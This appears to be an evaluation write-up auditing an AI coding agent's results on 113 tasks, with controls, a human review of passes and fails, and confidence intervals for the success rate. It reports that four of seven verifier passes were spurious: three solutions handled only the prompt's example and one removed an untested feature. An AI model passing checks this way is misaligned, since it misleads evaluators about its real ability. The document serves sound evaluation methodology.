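| Raw count | 7 passes in 452 trials (1.5%), from 113 tasks with four runs each |
| Controls | all 113 reference solutions passed; all 113 empty attempts failed; the verifiers accepted 5 of 226 known-wrong solutions |
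| Passes read | 7 of 7, by two reviewers who did not know the verdicts |
| Passes upheld | 3, on two tasks; each meets every requirement in the prompt |
| Passes rejected | 4; three handle only the example in the prompt, and one removes a feature that no test covers |
| Fails read | all 25 that failed a single test, and a random 100 of the other 420 |
| Fails reversed | 1 of the 25, on a third task, because the test required an error message that the prompt did not specify; none of the 100 |
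| Confirmed successes | 4 in 452 (0.9%) |
| 95% range for these trials | 4 to 14 successes (0.9% to 3.1%) |
| Claim | the agent solved at least three of the 113 tasks at least once, but it rarely succeeds |

The controls alone could not show whether the passes were real. If the verifiers accepted the agent's incorrect attempts as often as they accepted the known-wrong solutions, an agent that solved no tasks would get about ten passes.

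The upper end of the range comes from the 320 fails that nobody read. A check of a random 100 of the 420 fails found no wrong verdicts, but up to 10 of the others could still be successes. Reading another 100 without finding a wrong verdict would lower the upper limit from 14 successes to 8.

The range covers only these 452 trials and is valid only if the reviewers were right. A claim about similar tasks needs a wider interval. The agent had a confirmed success on 3 of the 113 tasks, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.6% to 7.6% for the share of similar tasks on which it would have at least one confirmed success in four attempts. These data would not support ranking the agent above another that had two or three confirmed successes.

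If the reviewers had rejected all seven passes and found no wrongly failed work, the right claim would be "no reliable evidence of success". The same wording fits if the evaluator did not keep the attempts and a plausible false pass rate could explain the count. It also fits if every working solution was a copy of the reference and "success" means solving the task independently. One upheld pass would make the wording wrong, because the agent would have solved at least one task.

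"No reliable evidence of success" is a weaker claim than "the agent cannot solve these tasks". The stronger claim requires evidence that the verifier would have passed correct work, or a review of the attempts it failed. Even if reviewers read all 452 attempts and found no successes, the agent's true success rate could be as high as 0.7%, assuming independent trials.
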